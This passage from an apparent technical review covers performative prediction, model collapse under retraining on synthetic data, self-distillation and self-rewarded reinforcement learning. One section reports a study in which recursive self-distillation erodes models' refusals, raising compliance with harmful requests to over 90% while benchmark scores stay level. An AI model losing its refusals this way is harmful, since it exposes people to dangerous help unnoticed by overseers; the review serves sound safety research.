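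Farina and Perdomo think their result explains why ordinary training prevents runaway feedback. The result also makes stability weak evidence of quality, because if ordinary training reaches stability however people respond to predictions, we can learn little from stability about whether their response was good.

### A stable model with the highest possible risk

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to a unique stable model, as the theorem guarantees, but that model has the highest performative risk of any model.

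Here is a version with one parameter. A video platform chooses how heavily to promote a type of video, from $\theta=0$ to $\theta=10$. Promotion costs $\theta^2/2$ and brings in revenue of $z\theta$, where $z$ is demand, so the loss is

$$\tfrac12\theta^2-z\theta .$$

Promotion also creates the demand, with $z=0.8\theta$. In each round, the platform measures demand and retrains as if demand were fixed, which gives a new promotion level equal to $z$. Starting from 10, the results are:

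| Round | Promotion in use | Loss of the model in use | Loss of the retrained model on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −30.0 | −32.0 |
| 2 | 8 | −19.2 | −20.5 |
| 3 | 6.4 | −12.3 | −13.1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | −0.54 | −0.58 |

In every round, retraining improves the loss on current data from $-0.30\theta^2$ to $-0.32\theta^2$, a gain of about 7%. Then the platform deploys the new model, demand falls, and the loss worsens to about $-0.19\theta^2$. Retraining starts from the model with the best performative risk available and converges to the one with the worst, where there is no promotion, no demand and a loss of zero.

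Developers usually test a new model against the current one on the same recent data, and here every new model would pass that test. Comparing the deployed models' losses across rounds would show the decline but not its cause, since demand could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to the model.

The general formula that Miller and colleagues derive for their example, in the notation used here, is

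$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\left(\tfrac{\gamma}{2}-bL\right)\theta^2 .$$

With $\gamma=L=1$ and $b=0.8$, this is $-0.30\theta^2$, as in the table. Retraining converges whenever $b$ is below 1, but the stable model is the best one if $b$ is below 0.5 and the worst one if $b$ is above 0.5.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most $2bL_z/\gamma$, where $L_z$ measures how quickly the loss can change as the data change. In the platform example $L_z$ is 10, so the bound is 16. Promotion levels span a range of only 10, so any two of them satisfy the bound.

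Rewriting the loss shows where retraining goes wrong:

$$\tfrac12\theta^2-z\theta=\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2-\tfrac12z^2 .$$

Retraining reduces the first term, the squared error in matching promotion to demand, but ignores the second because it takes $z$ as given. If the platform wanted only to predict demand, the loss would be the first term alone. Retraining would then produce the same sequence of models, 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, but the performative risk would be $0.02\theta^2$, and the final model would be the best one. So a developer can't tell which of these two situations they are in by watching the models converge.

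Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to reduce performative risk. Learning fits the current data better, and steering moves the data to a distribution where the loss is lower. When the platform cuts promotion from 10 to 8, learning lowers the loss by 2, but unintended steering raises it by 12.8. A platform that took steering into account would keep promotion at 10. That might be good for the platform's profits but bad for its users, because the loss doesn't measure whether the videos are worth watching.

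Miller and colleagues also identify cases where a developer can find the optimal model efficiently. Under an extra condition on the distribution map, performative risk is convex if $b$ is at most $\gamma/(2L)$, half the limit for convergence. For some simple kinds of feedback, it can be convex however strong the feedback is, as when an election forecast shifts the expected margin by an amount linear in the model's parameters. When the risk is convex, developers can search for the minimum directly, or estimate how the data change with the model and then minimise the predicted risk. Either way, they have to learn how the data would change under models other than the current one.

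### Predictions that match the outcomes they cause

Developers might accept a model more readily if its probabilities matched what happened. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the borrowers it gives a 70% risk of default do default. Outcome indistinguishability is a stricter standard, which requires that no test in a chosen set can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random using the model's probabilities.

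Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a developer can always find a predictor that meets this standard for many useful sets of tests, however strongly or abruptly predictions affect outcomes. The predictor may have to randomize some of its predictions, and the proof assumes that predictions don't change people's recorded features. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, choosing the right tests also guarantees that the predictor is performatively stable.

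But such a predictor can be almost useless. Perdomo imagines an event whose probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is exactly right. If a forecaster randomly announces either 50% or a tiny amount more, the event happens 51% of the time after the first announcement and about 49% after the second. Any test that varies continuously with the forecast gives nearly equal weight to the errors of the two announcements, so they cancel and the forecaster passes.

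The forecaster's squared error is about 0.25, the same as from forecasting 50% for every toss of a fair coin. If the forecaster announced 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time, and the squared error would be 0.01. Announcing 100% would give the same error. The forecast that passes the tests therefore has about 25 times the lowest possible error, and no fixed forecast does meaningfully worse.

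Squared error provides no basis for preferring a prediction of 0% to one of 100%, although the choice would matter enormously if the event were a bank run. Perdomo argues that people need to reconsider what predictions are for and choose a loss that reflects that purpose.

### A medical model that predicts better as more patients die

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical example of the problem, from medicine. A hypothetical hospital wants to reduce overtreatment of people with end-stage cancer with radiotherapy. It builds a model of six-month survival and treats only the patients predicted to live longest, who tend to have slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

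Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and that the hospital used to treat everyone. Patients with slow-growing tumours have a 70% chance of surviving six months with or without treatment. Those with fast-growing tumours have a 50% chance with treatment and a 30% chance without it. The model learns these patterns from past records, and the hospital now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%. After a while, it retrains the model on the new records:

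| | Before deployment | After deployment | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Actual survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Deaths among all 200 patients | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Neither metric gets worse, even though twenty more patients have died. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Deployment raises it because outcomes for patients with fast-growing tumours now differ more from those of the other group. The loss stays level at first, since a 50% prediction gives the same loss whether the patient lives or dies. Retraining then lowers it, because deaths among patients with fast-growing tumours have become easier to predict.

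A calibration check would reveal a change after deployment, because the model predicts 50% survival for a group in which only 30% survive. But retraining removes that discrepancy. The new model predicts 30%, the hospital continues to withhold treatment, and 30% survive, so the model is now calibrated and performatively stable even though the patients are no better off.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result about calibration, which in their setting means that a group's predicted risk equals its actual risk. If a model is calibrated both on historical data and after deployment, then for every group of patients, either their treatment didn't change or the change had no effect. The same prediction is correct before and after deployment, so the group's risk cannot have changed, and the model has not improved outcomes.

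The proof covers a model with a single yes-or-no feature and a different prediction for each group. With more features, a model could give the same prediction to two kinds of patient, one that the new treatment policy helped and one that it harmed. The gains and losses could cancel out, so the model could remain calibrated and pass both checks even if the policy had seriously harmed some patients.

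Falling accuracy can also be a good sign. Suppose 100 high-risk patients have a 30% chance of a heart attack and 100 low-risk patients have a 10% chance. Doctors start giving the high-risk group a preventive drug, and its risk falls to 15%. The drug prevents 15 heart attacks, but it also brings the two groups' risks closer together, so the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that withdrew the model because of its lower AUC would lose this benefit.

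Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that in their simplified setting, one can still tell from the direction of a change in AUC whether a model did harm, provided one also knows whether doctors previously treated everyone or no one and whether the predicted outcome is desirable. The setting assumes that the mix of patients stays the same and that the old policy ignored the feature the model uses. In their simulations, AUC rose for some harmful models even when treatment effects were not extreme, and the increase was sometimes more than 0.1.

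Repeated retraining can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts 9% for people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they no longer receive it. They die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's records won't show it, because none of them receive the treatment.

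### How retraining can recover a real signal

These examples show that a stable model can be bad, but not that stable models usually are. Hardt argues for optimism. He assumes that outcomes depend partly on something the model doesn't influence, and shows that repeated retraining can recover it even when the model's influence is much stronger.

Take a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. A high prediction makes the platform display the video more prominently, which increases watch time. If $f$ is the deployed model's prediction, the average outcome is

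$$\alpha f^*+b f .$$

Here $f^*$ is the model-independent signal, such as the quality of the video, and $\alpha$ is its strength. Retraining with squared error sets the next prediction equal to the average outcome, so

$$f_{t+1}=\alpha f^*+b f_t .$$

At a stable point, the two predictions are the same. Then $f=\alpha f^*+bf$, and solving for $f$ gives

$$f=\frac{\alpha}{1-b}\,f^* .$$

This is the same formula as for the stable model in the coin example. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by $b$, so retraining converges when $b$ is between −1 and 1.

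Suppose quality alone would lead people to watch three videos for 6, 4 and 2 minutes. With $b=0.9$, the stable predictions are 60, 40 and 20 minutes. The ranking and the ratios between the videos are correct, but each prediction is ten times what people would watch without promotion. The predictions match what people watch on the platform, so the inflation does not show up in the model's loss.

Even if the first model predicts 20, 40 and 60 minutes, in reverse order, retraining corrects the ranking after seven rounds. During that time, the loss makes the model look much better than it is. Promotion causes people to watch the videos for 24, 40 and 56 minutes at first, so the first model's predictions are wrong by at most four minutes. In general, the error that shows up in the data is $1-b$ times the distance from the stable point, so a wrong model appears more accurate when the feedback is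 stronger.

When $b$ is greater than 1, plain retraining amplifies its own errors without limit. Hardt shows that regularisation, a penalty on large predictions, can prevent this. If the developer adds $\delta f^2$ to the loss, the update and its fixed point become

$$f_{t+1}=\frac{\alpha f^*+b f_t}{1+\delta},\qquad f=\frac{\alpha}{1+\delta-b}\,f^* .$$

Retraining converges whenever $|b|<1+\delta$, so a large enough penalty makes it converge for any strength of feedback. With $b=1.5$ and $\delta=1$, the predictions for the three videos settle at 12, 8 and 4 minutes, but people watch them for 24, 16 and 8 minutes. The penalty makes the model predict half the actual watch time. The model ranks the videos correctly but isn't calibrated, and retraining without the penalty would change it.

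A platform that needs only a ranking can use normalisation instead. After each round, it rescales the whole set of predictions to a fixed overall size before deploying them. Hardt treats the predictions as an arrow with one coordinate for each video, so that two arrows in the same direction have the same ranking and the same ratios. If $\varphi_t$ is the angle between the model's arrow and the signal's, then

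$$\tan\frac{\varphi_t}{2}\le\left(\frac{b}{\alpha+b}\right)^t\tan\frac{\varphi_0}{2} .$$

The angle between the model and the signal goes to zero for any positive feedback, unless the model starts in exactly the opposite direction to the signal. If promotion has nine times the weight of quality, a model that starts at a right angle to the signal gets within 14 degrees of it in 20 rounds. If promotion has 99 times the weight, the angle may still be 79 degrees after 20 rounds.

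Hardt extends the basic result to yes-or-no outcomes and to choices among several categories, if feedback is linear in the scores the model turns into probabilities. His results on language models trained on mixed data, covered earlier, follow the same principle, with fresh real text as the signal.

### Where the ranking result fails

If the data contain no signal independent of the model, retraining has nothing to recover. With normalisation and positive feedback, the model then keeps whatever ranking it started with, and the data it influences continue to support that ranking.

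The ranking can also fail if feedback affects some items more than others. Suppose quality alone would lead people to watch a documentary for 6 minutes and a prank video for 4, but promotion has a stronger effect on the prank video. If $b$ is 0.2 for the documentary and 0.6 for the prank video, the stable predictions are 7.5 and 10 minutes, so the worse video ranks first. Hardt notes that even the sign of a prediction can be wrong when feedback varies in this way, because the formula divides by $1-b$, which is negative if $b$ is above 1. In the example, a penalty of $\delta=1$ would restore the right order, with predictions of about 3.3 and 2.9 minutes, but the developer would need to know that the original order was wrong.

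Feedback may also change over time. As long as it stays within a fixed limit, suitable regularisation still removes the influence of the starting model, but if conditions keep changing, there may be no single model for retraining to settle on. If recommendations permanently change people's tastes, part of what looks like an outside signal comes from earlier models.

Hardt also assumes that every kind of item keeps appearing in the data and that the developer has unlimited samples. A platform that stops showing low-ranked videos violates the first assumption, because it no longer learns how long people would watch them.

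Even when every assumption holds, the signal that retraining recovers may not be what people want. Hardt's example of $f^*$ is video quality, but the mathematics applies equally to the appeal of a misleading thumbnail. If that appeal exists independently of the model, retraining will recover it too.

Recovering the signal doesn't make a model optimal either. Suppose some of the demand in the promotion example doesn't depend on promotion, so that $z=1+0.8\theta$. Retraining now converges to $\theta=5$, which matches Hardt's formula, with a loss of −12.5. Promotion at 10 would give a lower loss of −40.

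In the radiotherapy example, the model ranks the two groups correctly by survival, since patients with slow-growing tumours live longer on average before deployment, after deployment and after retraining. But the hospital needed to know which patients would benefit from treatment, and the ranking put those patients last.

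## Experiments that retrain models on their own output

In neural networks, limited capacity, imperfect training and biased sampling occur together. Researchers have retrained such networks on their own output in a loop, holding out some real data to compare the loop's own metrics with performance on that data.

### The first experiments

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the problem wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model, OPT-125m, further on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later version on text generated by the one before. Perplexity on real test text rose at first, then fell back and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later models mostly wrote text that the original model would have rated as likely, but also began to write things the original would never have produced.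 Gizmodo quoted Shumailov as saying that models first lose variance and get worse on minority data, and only later break down fully. Average perplexity can miss the early stage, as in the hail example.

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, ran similar loops with image generators trained on faces and handwritten digits. They scored realism (precision) separately from coverage of the variety in real images (recall). When each model trained only on images from the previous one, both scores fell within five rounds, and by the tenth round the digits were illegible.

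Developers often make a generator favour typical images because these look cleaner. When Alemohammad and colleagues did this, realism went up, but variety fell even faster than before. The digits stayed legible, but the model eventually produced little more than one version of each. A developer who judged the images only by realism would have seen an improvement. A third score, for the overall distance between generated and real images, got worse in all of these loops.

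The team also found that adding the same real images every round slowed the decline, while adding enough new ones prevented it.

### What happens when developers keep the old data

In the harshest of these loops, each round's synthetic data replaces everything that came before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested how much this matters. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. They then either replaced the old stories with the new ones or added the new ones to the pool. These are the losses of the smallest model, which had 9 million parameters, on held-out original stories:

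| Training data | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace, temperature 1 | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Replace, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Replace, with a larger synthetic set each round | 1.82 | 2.18 | not reported |
| Add to the pool, temperature 1 | 1.82 | 1.74 | not reported |
| Add to the pool, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | not reported |

By round 4 only a quarter of the pool was original, yet the loss was slightly lower than at the start. The extra stories, or the extra training steps that came with them, seem to have helped a little. The third row shows that more synthetic text doesn't have the same effect if the developer discards the originals.

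Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression. If each round's data replace the last, the expected squared error after $n$ rounds is $n$ times that of the first fit. If the data accumulate, it is

$$1+\frac{1}{2^2}+\frac{1}{3^2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}$$

times that of the first fit, which never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. The data from round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the pool when they arrive, so their noise adds only $1/i^2$ to the squared error.

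Generated images can lose features even when a model's error stays bounded. The team also trained image models on an accumulating pool of faces. Error on real faces rose slowly, and glasses and other accessories became rare in the generated faces. But the final model could still accurately reconstruct the glasses in a real photo of someone wearing them, so a reconstruction test would have missed the change.

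Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, criticised the whole field for defining model collapse inconsistently. Two of the four authors had worked on the accumulation experiments. They read 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in loss on real data, an increase without limit, the loss of rare cases, and the appearance of invented content. Researchers could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. When Alemohammad and colleagues kept real faces in the training set, the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They took this as evidence of collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that keeping data avoids collapse. The OPT-125m result also counts as collapse under only some of the definitions. According to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge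 collapse* (2025), the field still had no general definition in December 2025.

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that many experiments don't resemble the way companies train large models. Existing internet data remains available after a model is trained, and companies collect more each time (Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 and 15 trillion for Llama 3). They are also getting better at filtering it. Under these conditions, Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic or unlimited increase in loss on real data. They expect models to lose some rare cases, but say it's unclear how many or how quickly.

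This is a strong argument about pre-training, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, but one part is weaker. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate, using a model that only copies word frequencies, that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. That calculation leaves out biased sampling, which did serious damage within ten rounds in both the earlier temperature example and the table above.

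Their forecast also doesn't cover later stages of training, where a developer may deliberately train a model mostly or entirely on its own output. Most of the newer experiments are about those stages.

### Perplexity that improves before it explodes

Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, repeatedly trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and its own output. After each round, Zhang measured perplexity on real validation text, and the average entropy of the model's next-word predictions on a fixed set of prompts. In a second version of the experiment, 10% of the training data stayed real throughout:

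| Round | Perplexity, main run | Entropy, main run | Perplexity, 10% real | Entropy, 10% real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 |
| 1 | 25.7 | 3.07 | 27.8 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 2.64 | 32.9 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 25.2 | 2.12 | 34.0 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 50.1 | 1.25 | 33.8 | 1.79 |
| 7 | 130.0 | 0.87 | 31.9 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 208.0 | 0.78 | 29.7 | 2.21 |

In the first two rounds of the main run, perplexity improved by a quarter while entropy fell by a quarter. The validation text came from outside the loop, so even a test on real data gave no sign of the breakdown that followed. Zhang calls this silent collapse and argues that the model was already deteriorating internally while its scores looked good.

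The mix of real and synthetic text may be a simpler explanation for at least part of this. Zhang's plan for the main experiments raised the synthetic share from zero to 25%, 50%, 75% and finally 100% in round 4. If the GPT-2 run followed the same plan, the model was still learning from real text in rounds 1 and 2, which could be why it improved, and perplexity doubled in the round when the training text became entirely synthetic. Zhang also generated the text for the main experiments at a temperature of 0.7 and left out the least likely words, which lowers entropy even if nothing else is wrong. In the version with 10% real data, entropy fell further in the first two rounds than in the main run, but the model ended with a slightly better perplexity than it started with.

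The main experiments used a small language model and TinyStories, with five separate runs. Zhang dated the hidden collapse to the round when entropy fell below half its starting value, or when a similar measure of change in the model's internal activity gave a clearer signal. The visible collapse began when perplexity rose above five times its lowest value so far and never came back down. The hidden collapse came first in all five runs, by a median of two rounds. It typically began in round 4, and the visible collapse in round 6.

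That warning depends heavily on the thresholds. In the GPT-2 run, entropy first fell below half its starting value in round 4, three rounds before perplexity passed five times its minimum. But perplexity had already more than doubled by round 4, so a developer with a stricter limit on perplexity would have noticed the problem just as early.

Zhang then tested how hard it was to repair the model, using versions saved from one of the five runs. The figures are perplexities after retraining on a mixture of synthetic and real stories:

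| Saved after | 0.5% real, 400 steps | 2% real, 800 steps | 10% real, 1,600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 41.4 |
| Round 4 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 36.9 |
| Round 6 | 92.0 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| Round 8 | 123.9 | 61.3 | 38.8 |

With very little real data, the later models were much harder to repair. The table gives little support for Zhang's conclusion that models become harder to repair before the damage is visible. The round 4 model recovered better than the round 2 model, and recovery declined only from round 6, when a typical run had already visibly collapsed. With more real data and more training, all four models recovered to about the same level.

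Zhang also built a controller that reduces the synthetic share as entropy falls. When entropy is half its starting value, for example, the controller uses a quarter of the planned share. Perplexity ended at 11.9 with the controller, compared with an average of about 190 million in the uncontrolled runs. But a fixed synthetic share of 0.27, the controller's own average, did slightly better at 10.9, and applying the controller's adjustments in random order gave 11.6. So keeping plenty of real data kept perplexity low, and monitoring entropy added no benefit on this task. Zhang argues that a developer wouldn't know the right share in advance and that a controller could adapt to changing conditions, but the experiments didn't test this.

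Zhang's results therefore fit the objection of Schaeffer and colleagues quite well. The models were small, and they collapsed only when the real data ran out. The results also show that a good score on real text in one round doesn't guarantee that the next few rounds of the same procedure will be safe.

### Fluent text with wrong facts

A model can predict text fairly well while getting facts wrong. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested text prediction and factual accuracy separately. They repeatedly trained Gemma 3 1B, a small chatbot from Google. The model's own continuations of short Wikipedia passages made up 25%, 50% or 100% of the training data, and any remainder came from Wikipedia itself. They then asked the model 100 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects: global facts, world religions, geography, US history and world history.

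The paper describes three stages. At first, the model keeps its knowledge. Then its accuracy falls, but it still answers confidently and in the right format. In the last stage, it no longer follows the instructions, and its accuracy drops to 28% or less (guessing would give about 25%). With 100% synthetic data, the model entered the second stage within a few rounds and then reached the third. With 50%, it entered the second stage around the middle of the experiment, and with 25%, towards the end.

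One question was about Spain's motives in the Americas. The model initially chose the correct answer, expanding Spanish territory, with probability 0.999. By round 6 of the run with 25% synthetic data, it chose "escaping oppression at home" with probability 0.936, which rose to 0.982 by round 10.

In the fully synthetic run, the model's perplexity on its own text stayed level between rounds 5 and 10 while its perplexity on real Wikipedia text climbed steeply, as the split of loss into entropy and KL divergence predicts. Another automatic score, which used a separate model to rate whether the chatbot's answers agreed with the correct ones, was even more misleading. It rose late in the run because long passages of gibberish happened to share words with the correct answers.

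The 25% run is more realistic, since three-quarters of its training text was real in every round. But the experiment had no run with only real text, so some of the loss may come from repeatedly training a chatbot on fragments of Wikipedia, which contain no questions or instructions. Still, the decline was faster at higher synthetic shares, which suggests that synthetic text made it worse.

The type of prompt also affected how soon the model failed. On US history, with 50% synthetic data, the model failed by round 6 if the prompt included worked examples, but lasted until round 8 if the prompt asked for a short answer. The order of failure is more reliable than the exact accuracies, because the paper reports an average of 72% for short answers while its graph never goes much above 35%.

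Keisha and colleagues slowed the decline when they chose Wikipedia passages about religion and tested the model on world religions. The model lost about 0.05 percentage points of accuracy per round, compared with 0.84 with the general passages. Over 14 rounds, that is a loss of less than one point instead of about 12. Since they chose passages that resembled the test questions, we can't tell whether the model's other knowledge survived as well.

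### Separating feedback from synthetic text

In all these loops, the model learns from synthetic text, and what it learns changes the text it learns from next. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) designed the experiments in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* to separate these two effects. In test-time training, a model keeps adjusting some of its parameters while people are using it. This lets it retain information from a long document after the text has left its attention window, the stretch of recent text it can use directly.

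Each trial began with about 8,000 tokens of a real book. The model then wrote 105 chunks of about 1,000 tokens each and updated itself after every chunk. From time to time, the researchers paused it and measured its loss on later passages from the same book. For comparison, they ran the same model without updating it on its own text.

By the end, the updates had raised the loss on real text by 3.01 nats in a model labelled 125M, 6.00 in one labelled 760M and 0.40 in one labelled 3B. The smallest model's perplexity was about 600 with the updates and about 30 without them. The two versions had performed about equally well at first, so a short test would not have revealed the problem.

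**Fixed generation.** Luo and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original model write all the text that a second copy trained on. The second copy still updated after every chunk, but its updates no longer affected the text it trained on next. This removed more than 98% of the damage in both models they tested, leaving 0.05 nats in one and 0.07 in the other. In a separate test, the copy that learned from the frozen model moved further from its starting parameters than the closed-loop model did, yet suffered far less damage.

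**Recorded replay.** The researchers also saved the text from a loop that had gone wrong and gave it to a model that had been working on other books. Having this text in its attention window raised the model's loss on real text by 1.61 nats. When the model also learned from the text, the total increase was 3.87 nats, so about 2.27 nats came from the updates.

Finally, to measure the effect of a single update, they made two identical copies of a model partway through a run, gave both the same chunk, and kept the resulting update in only one. In the closed loop, keeping the update lowered the model's loss on that chunk by 0.035 nats on average but raised its loss on the next real passage by 0.038. This increase grew from 0.006 nats near the start of a run to 0.113 near the end. When a frozen model had written the earlier text, the update lowered loss on the chunk by 0.145 nats and raised loss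 on the next real passage by only 0.002.

A developer watching the model's loss on its training text would therefore have seen every type of update lower it on average. The size of the drop did not indicate how harmful an update was, since the least harmful updates lowered the loss most.

The harm was also uneven. In one test of text from late in the recorded runs, learning from a passage raised the loss on real text by an average of 0.75 nats, but the median increase was 0.006. All increases above half a nat came from four of the 24 runs. As in the Gaussian simulations of Xu and colleagues, a few runs largely determined the average.

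Real text helped most when it arrived regularly. Replacing 21 of the 105 chunks with real ones, evenly spaced, removed 93% of the harm. Replacing 33 evenly spaced chunks removed 94%, but grouping the 33 real chunks together removed only about 40%. A developer therefore can't judge whether a loop is safe from the synthetic share alone, because it also matters how long the model goes without outside text.

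Luo and colleagues then tried keeping an update only if it didn't worsen the model's loss on a separate passage of real text. This rule removed nearly all the harm, but in the smallest model it kept only 22 of 936 updates, which is close to not updating at all. When all the text was real, the same rule kept 89 of 113 updates and the model still benefited from learning.

Learning from its own text also harmed a different model, Qwen3-4B, trained with a standard algorithm, so the method of updating wasn't the cause either. The model's loss on real text rose by 1.23 nats, whereas learning from real text lowered it by 0.17. In a simulated online shop, an agent that learned from its own actions completed 10.5% of tasks exactly, compared with 18% when a frozen model supplied the actions and 16% with no such learning.

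These results agree with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues. Adding synthetic data to a growing pool weakens the link between the latest model and the next model's training data, and fixed generation removes it. The results are not a sound basis for predicting what will happen to models trained on the web. But a model that learns while it writes can easily produce a long stretch of text without any outside input, so the objection that the experimental conditions are unrealistic is weaker for such a model.

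### Self-distillation that weakens refusals

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found a different kind of damage. In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher receives extra text, such as a hint or feedback, and the student learns to give the same word probabilities without it. The updated student then becomes the next teacher. The loss is the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities on text the model wrote, so it measures only how well the student agrees with the teacher.

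The researchers used 20 harmful requests that the starting models either refused or answered safely. The extra text was either the word "Excellent" or the sentence "I like Owls". Neither made the starting models more willing to help with harmful requests. But after several training passes through the 20 requests with "Excellent" and teacher-written training text, Phi-4 14B complied with 94% of a separate set of 440 harmful requests, up from 26%. Qwen3 14B went from 31% to 97%. When the student wrote the training text, the two models reached about 50%.

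Their scores on grade-school math and instruction following did not fall. Both tests have outside ground truth, but neither measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

As in the experiments on test-time training, the harm disappeared when the researchers broke the loop. Compliance didn't rise if the teacher stayed frozen as the original model, and ordinary training on the teacher's original 20 safe answers slightly reduced it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the extra text slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that each round amplifies the change. They found that the models had changed most in those first few words, where earlier research located much of the effect of safety training. Larger models changed more. Compliance fell slightly in the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, but rose by 64 percentage points in the one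 with 32 billion.

They also replaced the fixed words with feedback from another language model, which played a friendly user and was told to accept refusals and never push for more. Compliance in Qwen3 14B still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. In the version where the simulated user responded to the model's answers, it had to be positive about everything, so it praised refusals at first and unsafe answers later. Its feedback therefore gave no indication of which was better.

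These figures are the worst observed, because the researchers reported the point in training where each model was most harmful, excluding points where it had begun to produce nonsense. Training on randomly chosen harmless requests didn't cause the problem. To produce it with harmless requests alone, the researchers used an algorithm to find the ones most likely to weaken refusals. Compliance then reached 83% in Qwen3 14B and 70% in Phi-4 14B, but the models reached only 24% and 21% on a second test, which scores how harmful the answers are.

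The argument about accumulating data doesn't settle this case, because the experiment started from finished chatbots and involved no pre-training. The experiment doesn't show that self-distillation usually makes models less safe, since compliance stayed about the same or fell when the extra text was "Do not help with my request".

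## Experiments in which a model rewards its own answers

Self-distillation trains a model to match its own word probabilities, whereas reinforcement learning needs a reward that separates good answers from bad ones. In maths, a program usually compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. But reference answers are expensive, and nobody has them for the hardest problems, so several teams have had the model reward its own answers.

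### Rewards for agreement and for confidence

The most common method is the majority-vote reward. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba. Each training step had four parts:

1. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 questions.
2. A program extracted the final answers and took the most frequent answer to each question as its label.
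3. Solutions ending in that answer earned a reward of 1, and all others earned 0.
4. The training algorithm made solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

The updated model then wrote and labelled the solutions for the next step.

Suppose 13 of the 32 solutions to a question end in 12, ten end in 15, and the other nine end in various other numbers. The average reward is 13/32, or about 0.41. If the correct answer is 15, the ten correct solutions earn nothing, and training makes them less likely. The method assumes that the most frequent answer is correct more often than a single sampled answer, which earlier research had found to be generally true.

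Certainty-based rewards instead score how confident the model was while writing a solution. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compares majority voting with four such rewards. In the formulas, $T$ is the number of tokens in the solution, $\pi_t$ is the model's probability distribution for token $t$, $y_t$ is the token it wrote, $H$ is entropy, and $U$ is the uniform distribution over tokens.

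| Reward | Formula | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac1T\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U\,\Vert\,\pi_t)$ | Distributions far from uniform |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac1T\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ | Little doubt about each next token |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac1T\sum_t \ln \pi_t(y_t)$ | Likely tokens, on average |
| Probability | $\prod_t \pi_t(y_t)$ | A likely solution as a whole |

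None of these formulas contains the correct answer.

### Why the favourite answer takes over

He et al. derive how majority-vote training changes a model's answers to a single question. As in RLHF, the policy maximises its average reward minus $\kappa$ times its KL divergence from a reference policy. At the maximum, $r-\kappa\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ has the same value for every answer, because otherwise moving some probability from one answer to another would increase the objective. The best policy therefore multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\kappa}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

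The reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest. If the majority answer starts with a share $p$ of the probability, its new share is

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\kappa}}{p\,e^{1/\kappa}+1-p} .$$

In other words, each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\kappa}$. Suppose that $\kappa=1$, that the majority answer starts at 40%, and that the updated policy becomes the reference for the next update. The last column assumes that the majority answer is wrong and the correct one starts at 30%:

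| Full updates | Average self-reward | Accuracy if the majority is right | Accuracy if the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 64% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 83% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 93% | 3% |

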